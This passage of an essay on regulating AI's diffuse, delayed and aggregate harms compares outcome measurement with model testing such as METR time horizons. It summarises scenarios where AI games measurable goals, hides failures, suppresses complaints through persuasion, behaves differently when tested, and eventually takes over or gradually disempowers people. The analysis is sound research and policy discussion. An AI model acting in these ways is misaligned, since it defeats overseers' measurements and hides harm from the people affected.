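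Product safety law covers mental health, but in Kommerskollegium's view only if a risk is concrete, immediate and attributable to the product. The Digital Services Act recognises systemic risks but sets no threshold at which a gradual, lawful effect obliges anyone to act. One set of authorities oversees products and another oversees platforms, and none has a clear mandate for long-term effects on society.

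Kommerskollegium wants regulators to make better use of existing laws and doesn't propose new ones. Regulators would treat addictive design and recommendation algorithms as central risks under the Digital Services Act, enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, and get better access to data. This is quicker than passing a new law, and the TikTok case suggests it can achieve something. But it leaves out products that existing laws don't cover, which may include many chatbots.

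Smuha would go further and borrow three tools from environmental law, which can protect a river even if nobody can prove that its pollution made them ill. The first is public oversight. Before a public body adopted an AI system, it would have to publish an assessment of the system's likely effects on society, including democracy and the rule of law, and let people comment. The second is public monitoring by an agency, modeled on the European Environment Agency, that would collect independent information on how AI affects society. The third is a set of procedural rights. Anyone could ask for information about an AI system the government uses, or challenge a decision to adopt it without a proper assessment, and they wouldn't have to show that it had harmed them.

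Monitoring is the most useful of these for the rise in depression, because an agency could start regular surveys before a product spread, giving researchers the baseline they usually lack. The procedural rights would help less, because they mainly concern decisions by public authorities, whereas people choose to use chatbots at home. Smuha only suggests exploring whether to extend these rights.

### Regulation by conjecture

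Rules that don't require a victim could let officials restrict a product because of a harm they have only imagined. People once worried that novels, comic books and television were damaging the young. A company can never disprove a worry like that, because no study can rule out a small effect that takes ten years to appear. Mistaken restrictions have statistical victims too, such as people who would have avoided depression with the help of a chatbot that regulators delayed. Such rules could also threaten free speech, because a rule about how a chatbot affects people's beliefs can easily become a rule about what they may read. According to Kommerskollegium, China can intervene on a large scale against lawful but harmful content, through state control that is incompatible with democratic values.

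Kommerskollegium responds to the related worry about innovation by arguing that drugs, food additives and financial products all face risk assessments in advance, and that this hasn't prevented innovation in those industries. The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because drug companies have to run trials on a product that stays the same, whereas chatbots change every few months, and because drug approval does delay some useful treatments. Kommerskollegium also argues that the evidence of AI's effects is stronger than people often acknowledge, citing a 2012 experiment in which Facebook messages influenced whether some of 61 million users voted. The experiment shows that a platform can change behaviour slightly on a huge scale, but getting more people to vote isn't a harm.

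It does offer a safeguard, which is that any new measure should rest on an assessment showing that its effects can be "monitored, measured and verified". If this meant counting identified victims, no measure against a diffuse harm could pass. If population estimates are enough, a measure against the rise in depression could pass easily, because surveys would show whether the rate fell. The objection is much stronger as a demand for evidence of injury than as a demand to identify the people injured. Governments limit air pollution without knowing whose deaths they prevent, and few people would say those limits rest on conjecture.

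For many effects of AI, though, even population estimates don't exist yet. Nobody knows how growing up with chatbots affects adults, so banning teenagers from using them on those grounds would be largely guesswork. It is much easier to justify requiring companies to support surveys before a launch and to keep usage records that researchers can study. This requirement is far less burdensome than a ban, governments can drop it if nothing turns up, and it produces the evidence they would need to decide on anything stricter. They would still have to decide how large an effect justifies stepping in. California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for sudden disasters, but neither it nor the Digital Services Act sets one for a rise in the rate of depression.

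## Whether outcome measurement has a scaling limit of its own

A law that capped how far chatbots may raise the rate of depression would work only if someone could measure the rise. Counting harm to people requires no understanding of the model, but diffuse, delayed and aggregate harms can escape the count anyway. Outcome measurement may therefore have its own scaling limit, a point beyond which it stops working as the thing it measures grows. The argument goes like this:

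1. Outcome measurement examines people, so it doesn't get harder as models get more complex.
2. It needs an affected person, an outcome that appears during the study, and a comparison with people who were unaffected.
3. A diffuse harm has no identifiable victim, a delayed harm has no outcome during the study, and an aggregate harm leaves no unaffected comparison.
4. Such harms are a large part of what AI does to people, or become so as its use spreads.
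5. Model complexity plays no part in removing the victim, the outcome or the comparison.
6. So outcome measurement has a limit set by how many people use AI, how long its effects take and how much people's outcomes depend on each other.

The argument that outcome measurement has a scaling limit of its own is a reconstruction, though writers in both AI ethics and AI safety have come close to making it. If diffuse, delayed and aggregate harms turned out to be a small part of what AI does, the limit would still exist, but it wouldn't matter much.

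### When an injury is hard to recognise

Counting the hours a man spent in a cell takes no technical skill, whatever software put him there, but most measures of harm are less direct. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments of algorithms with older kinds, such as those for building projects. They argue that what assessors call an "impact" is only a stand-in for harm. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how much pollution a project will add to a river, not how many people the water will make ill.

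A stand-in measure can leave out what matters most. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced software to help officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the child will end up in foster care. Abuse that nobody reports could leave both figures unchanged. In 2018 a consulting firm assessed Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar. According to Metcalf and colleagues, its report covered rights such as security and privacy but didn't mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. That harm was neither diffuse nor delayed, but the assessors were following guidelines that listed rights rather than injured people.

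These failures come from choices about what to measure, and they can happen with simple software as easily as with complex software. Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, raises a harder problem in *What failure looks like*. He fears that AI will pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, at the expense of goals that aren't. In a comment under the post, he imagines systems trained to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thinks the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. To see the problem, someone would have to understand "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension".

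If an AI hid a pension fund's losses in contracts that no accountant could follow, the savers would look well off for 20 years. When they retired and the money wasn't there, anyone could count the loss. Complexity can therefore turn a harm that people would have noticed early into a delayed one, but it doesn't make the injury harder to count once it has happened.

### Giving up the named victim

Outcomes can be measured without identifying who was harmed, as estimates of deaths from air pollution show. So even if individual outcome measurement misses a harm that is only diffuse, measuring outcomes across a population can still detect it.

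Population methods still need some people to be more exposed than others, and someone to record the outcome in time to act on it. Given enough time, they can detect a delayed harm such as the damage from leaded petrol, but the result may come too late for a particular decision. Assessing a system before launch avoids the wait, but as Watkins, Moss and colleagues point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, such an assessment has to rely on evidence such as earlier uses and test results, and the timing of an assessment affects which kinds of impact it brings into focus.

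Outcome measurement misses an aggregate harm only once the harm has reached every group that researchers could compare. The argument for a scaling limit therefore applies only to harms that reach everyone before their effects appear, such as a slow loss of trust in the courts across a whole country. These are far from all diffuse, delayed and aggregate harms, but they may include some of the worst.

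In practice, though, the original version is closer to the truth. Incident databases, serious-incident reports and most lawsuits still depend on identifying a particular person or event, and nobody has run a population study for most uses of AI. This gap comes from a lack of effort, which money and planning could fix, rather than from a limit of the method.

### How much harm is out of sight

The argument is weakest on whether such harms are a large part of what AI does. The best evidence suggests that the effect on loneliness may be very small, the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, and nobody has shown that programmers know less than they did before Stack Overflow collapsed.

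It is also hard to see how anyone could use a method to measure how much that same method misses. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". An organisation says that its assessment is adequate because it detects the possible harms, but it knows what those harms are only from the assessment. They propose bringing in people with other kinds of knowledge, including those the system affects, and giving an outside body the power to demand changes. This would help more with harms that people experience but assessors ignore than with harms too small for anyone to experience as harms.

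More use also doesn't automatically make hidden harm a larger share of the total. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 injuries a year that investigators can trace and 1,000 they can't. If the number of users doubles and nothing else changes, there will be 2,000 of each, and half will still be hidden. The hidden share would grow only if hidden harms rose faster than use, as they might if they resembled the overfished lake, where the damage comes suddenly once enough people fish.

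A better reason to expect the hidden share to grow is that companies fix problems they can see. If the developer of this chatbot prevented 900 of the original 1,000 traceable injuries, the 1,000 hidden ones would make up 91 percent of the total. Christiano has a similar worry on a larger scale, that people who deal well with small failures may never get the medium-sized failure that would have warned them of a big one. But total injuries in the chatbot example fall from 2,000 to 1,100, so the hidden share can grow because the developer has reduced harm.

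Benefits can be just as thinly spread. Suppose better health information from chatbots lowered the annual risk of a fatal heart attack from 100 to 98 in 100,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would prevent 24,000 deaths a year, and none of the people saved could know it. Anyone who argues from unmeasured harms that AI is worse than it looks has to explain why harms would escape measurement more often than benefits. In some cases they might, because people choose products for benefits they can feel, so the effects they overlook may be worse on average than the ones they notice. But that is a guess about people's choices, and the limits of measurement alone don't support it.

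### Speed, reach and persuasion

Leaded petrol shows that diffuse and delayed harm doesn't require a complex cause, and an expert could easily understand a bank's rounding fee or a traffic jam. These problems can therefore arise without model complexity, but there are several reasons to think it may contribute to them in the case of AI.

AI products change faster than slow harms appear, which makes those harms hard to study. This rapid change comes from competition and the pace of research, not from the models' complexity. A crude app that its developer redesigned every month would be harder to study over ten years than a very complex model that stayed the same.

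More capable systems can also do more things for more people, so they affect more of the outcomes that people share. A calculator could never have spread into friendships and hiring, because it can't keep anyone company or write a job application. The comparison group disappears because so many people use these systems, and they do so partly because the systems are capable.

The most serious objection concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. This held even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

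If an AI can change people's minds about public issues, it might also change their minds about whether it has harmed them. Suppose one chatbot harms 1,000 users and 40 percent of them complain, while its successor harms 2,000 but is so reassuring that only 10 percent complain. Complaints would fall from 400 to 200 even though twice as many users were harmed, and an investigator who relied on complaints would conclude that the successor was safer.

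Nobody has shown that chatbots persuade people to overlook harms. Changing someone's mind about a policy is different from persuading them to overlook their own loneliness. The nearest evidence is that users tended to approve of conversations in which Claude seemed likely to distort their beliefs, but their approval doesn't show that Claude persuaded anyone to overlook a harm.

It is also unclear how closely persuasion depends on the complexity of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of AI's advantage to the amount of information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), earlier large experiments found that persuasion depended mainly on how many facts the answers contained, rather than on model size or tailoring messages to individuals.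 A fairly simple system with plenty of facts might therefore persuade almost as well. But it would still have to find relevant facts and fit them to the conversation, so capability must matter to some extent.

Some outcome measures, such as death certificates and doctors' detection rates with the AI switched off, don't depend on what users think. Persuasive AI can bias surveys, complaints and ratings, and to a lesser extent diagnoses, since a patient has to decide to see a doctor first. Most of the evidence on mental health and trust comes from asking people, so it is vulnerable to this bias.

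The claim that model complexity plays no part is therefore too strong. Outcome measurement can fail even when the model is simple, but a more capable AI may spread further and interfere more with the reports that researchers rely on.

### Plenty of users but no comparison

Outcome measurement may have a scaling limit even though more users make an effect easier to detect. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot, in a country of 300 million people, raises the rate of psychiatric emergencies among its users from 10 to 11 in 100,000 a year. The table shows the chance that a comparison of all users with all non-users would detect the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the two groups were otherwise alike.

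| Share using the chatbot | Users | Non-users | Chance of detecting the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 299.7 million | 8% |
| 1% | 3 million | 297 million | 38% |
| 10% | 30 million | 270 million | over 99% |
| 50% | 150 million | 150 million | over 99% |
| 90% | 270 million | 30 million | over 99% |
| 99% | 297 million | 3 million | 41% |
| 99.9% | 299.7 million | 300,000 | 8% |

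If a share p of N people use the product, the precision of the comparison is roughly proportional to

N × p × (1 − p)

A comparison of users with non-users can best detect a diffuse harm when half the population uses the AI system, and it is impossible when nobody or everybody does. A study with the usual 80 percent power would be possible from about 3 percent adoption to about 97 percent. If a harm is only diffuse, growth in adoption therefore makes it easier to detect until half the population uses the system and harder after that, but a shortage of non-users becomes a problem only near full adoption.

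Other problems would start earlier. The last non-users are likely to be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than users, so the two groups would no longer be alike. For an aggregate harm, the figures in the last column would be misleading at every level of adoption, because non-users are harmed too.

Delay becomes a scaling limit when a product spreads faster than its harm appears. Delay alone isn't one, because the number of users doesn't change how long a harm takes to appear. Suppose a chatbot causes a harm that takes ten years to appear, and everyone in a country adopts it within three. When the first harm appeared seven years later, there would be no non-users left for comparison. Researchers could still compare people who had used it for ten years with people who had used it for seven, as long as someone had recorded when each of them started. After another three years, the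 last adopters would also have reached ten years, and a harm that appeared at ten years and got no worse would be equally common in both groups.

The phrase "scaling limit" therefore fits, though less neatly than the numbered argument implies. The limit depends on how evenly a product has spread, not on a particular number of users, and a government or company can postpone it by introducing the product later in some places than in others.

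### The 16-hour limit in model testing

Testing models directly has reached a limit too. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert takes, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. METR has people attempt each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. Since 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

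The main difficulty is a lack of long tasks. Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, requires tasks that it often fails, and very capable models fail few of the existing ones. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, but the analysis is consistent with anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction.

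Outcome measurement runs short of people who don't use AI to compare with, and time-horizon measurement runs short of tasks that the model can't do. Both can also fall behind. METR's evaluations typically take one to two weeks, and its page lists several recent models it hasn't measured. Results from either method don't transfer easily to a new setting. A finding about loneliness is little evidence about programming, and a METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

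METR can build longer tasks, but this gets expensive because people have to do them first. If three experts each attempted 30 tasks that take 100 hours each, they would work 9,000 hours in total, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person. METR finds that time horizons have been growing exponentially, so the cost of keeping up would probably grow exponentially too. More funding would not provide a comparison population that has never used AI, or shorten the wait for harms that take ten years to appear.

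A tester can also rerun a test, which nobody can do with a society. METR runs each model on the same task six separate times and can give an identical task to another model. Every study of people lacks a counterfactual, but this is hardly a problem here because the tester can observe both versions. Researchers cannot measure the effects of chatbots on society this way, because they cannot observe how the world since 2022 would have developed without them.

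Failures are also easier to notice in model testing than in studies of people. If a model passes nearly every test, the testers know that they need harder ones, and METR put a warning on its chart. When a study of people misses a harm because it ended too soon or because the comparison group suffered the harm too, the result looks the same as a finding of no harm. A company could publish it in good faith as evidence that its product is safe.

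Outcome measurement has one clear advantage, though, because hospital records and unemployment figures reflect what happened in ordinary use. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so a good test result may not carry over. People in trials also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, but researchers can avoid this by using existing records.

Because of these differences, each method can partly make up for the other's limits. A newly released model has few long-term users to study but can be tested. An older one may have hundreds of millions of users whose outcomes researchers can track, even if its developers have lost interest in testing it. The hardest case is a model that is too capable for the tests and is used almost everywhere within weeks of its release.

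### Slow catastrophes

Some AI safety writers, who have usually worried about sudden disasters, describe harms that would gradually escape outcome measurement, though they give different reasons why.

Christiano thinks the measuring itself causes the harm. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might at first do so by reducing crime, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Citizens would at first notice and demand better measures, but he expects that checking them would eventually become too hard for people and be left to other AI systems with measurable goals of their own. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. According to *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the scenario assumes that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much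 larger for machine learning than for human institutions.

Christiano's account supports the idea that outcome measurement has a limit, but it contradicts the claim that the limit is unrelated to the model. A score becomes less informative as an AI gets better at raising it, and this would be true even if the harm were large, immediate and confined to a few people.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this halfway state would be unstable. He argued that if people still had AI that was fairly well aligned with their wishes, they would use it to undo such harms, and if they had lost the power to undo them, they would soon lose control of the future altogether. Christiano accepted that the slow stage could look brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover following perhaps a year or so later. On that timeline, a ten-year study would be useless, and the harm would not be slow enough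 for researchers to catch by waiting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about people losing influence over economies, cultures and states. It argues that these systems mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Each system could then make the others worse, for example if companies used their wealth to change the law.

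None of this has to make anyone poorer. In the United States, labour's share of the economy has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If output tripled while that share fell to 30 percent, workers would earn 50 percent more, and a survey of living standards would show a clear improvement. But the economy would depend on their work half as much, and employers would have less to fear from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and think growth could mask it. A survey that measured influence might detect it, so the problem is partly which outcome is measured.

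Kulveit and colleagues also recognise the problem of comparison. They write that people find it hard to see how much they owe to being needed "because we have never seen its absence". They also say that many systems they would like to measure have no external reference point. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These are sensible things to record, but they are surrogate outcomes. A company that let AI make most of its decisions might serve people better or worse than before, and Kulveit and colleagues ask how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement.

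Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040 after years of disinformation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses, a cyberattack on power grids on three continents sets off market crashes, riots and wars.

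Many of the earlier harms in her story are easy to see, because people know when they have lost a job or had their identity stolen. But studying each harm separately would miss the danger, which comes from their combination. Imagine a city that collapses in a blackout only if its phones, banks and police all fail. The failures are independent and each normally has a 1 percent chance, so the chance of collapse is one in a million. AI raises each chance to 10 percent. Someone who studied only one service would find that the risk of collapse had risen to 10 in a million, an increase of 9. Adding the three increases gives 27 in a million. With all three services weaker at once, the actual risk is 1,000 in a million, an increase of 999.

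Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that recognising the complexity allows better monitoring, which would look for critical thresholds and early signs of instability. Her reply describes what researchers need more than how to get it, and she acknowledges that finding such warning signs is still an open question. Her main comparison is with climate science, but AI has no equivalent of greenhouse gas concentration, a single quantity that everyone can measure and that drives most of the damage.

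Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for imagining a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies notice change, argue about it and organise against it. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for temporary recoveries, but his general point is good, since people don't need a study before they protest or boycott a product. But he also says that people respond to a situation as they understand it, and that a false rumour can bring down a sound bank, so a public that reacts to harms nobody has measured may stop the wrong thing.

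### Which field the argument helps

These limits on outcome measurement could give some support to safety researchers who doubt the methods of AI ethics. Someone who can't understand a model can't just rely on watching what happens to people, because the worst effects may appear late or leave no unaffected group for comparison. But people in AI ethics are already familiar with this argument. Metcalf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the harms of algorithmic systems are "dispersed and aggregate", and warned that assessments might measure something too distant from what people experience. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), a later paper from the same group, notes that courts often don't recognise algorithmic harms as injuries they can rule on, and argues that impact assessments could give the public procedural rights instead.

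The argument also doesn't support the idea that studying models would fill the gap. Metcalf and colleagues say that error rates, security tests and AI safety researchers' interpretability work are essential, but that an assessment using only these would not be effective. This is especially true of aggregate harm. Someone who understood every calculation inside ChatGPT still wouldn't know how many programmers would stop posting on Stack Overflow, because that depends on the programmers. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, arguing that society could drift away from what people want even if every individual system followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly says that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, and concludes that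 much of the work of managing it would have to happen in society.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two fields should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. She proposes central control over the most advanced models and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do to catch risks that build up across banks. Such a network would be more likely than any single study to notice several services weakening at once. But if AI reached every sector and country at about the same time, the network would have no unaffected sector or country to use as a comparison, and could only compare the present with the past.
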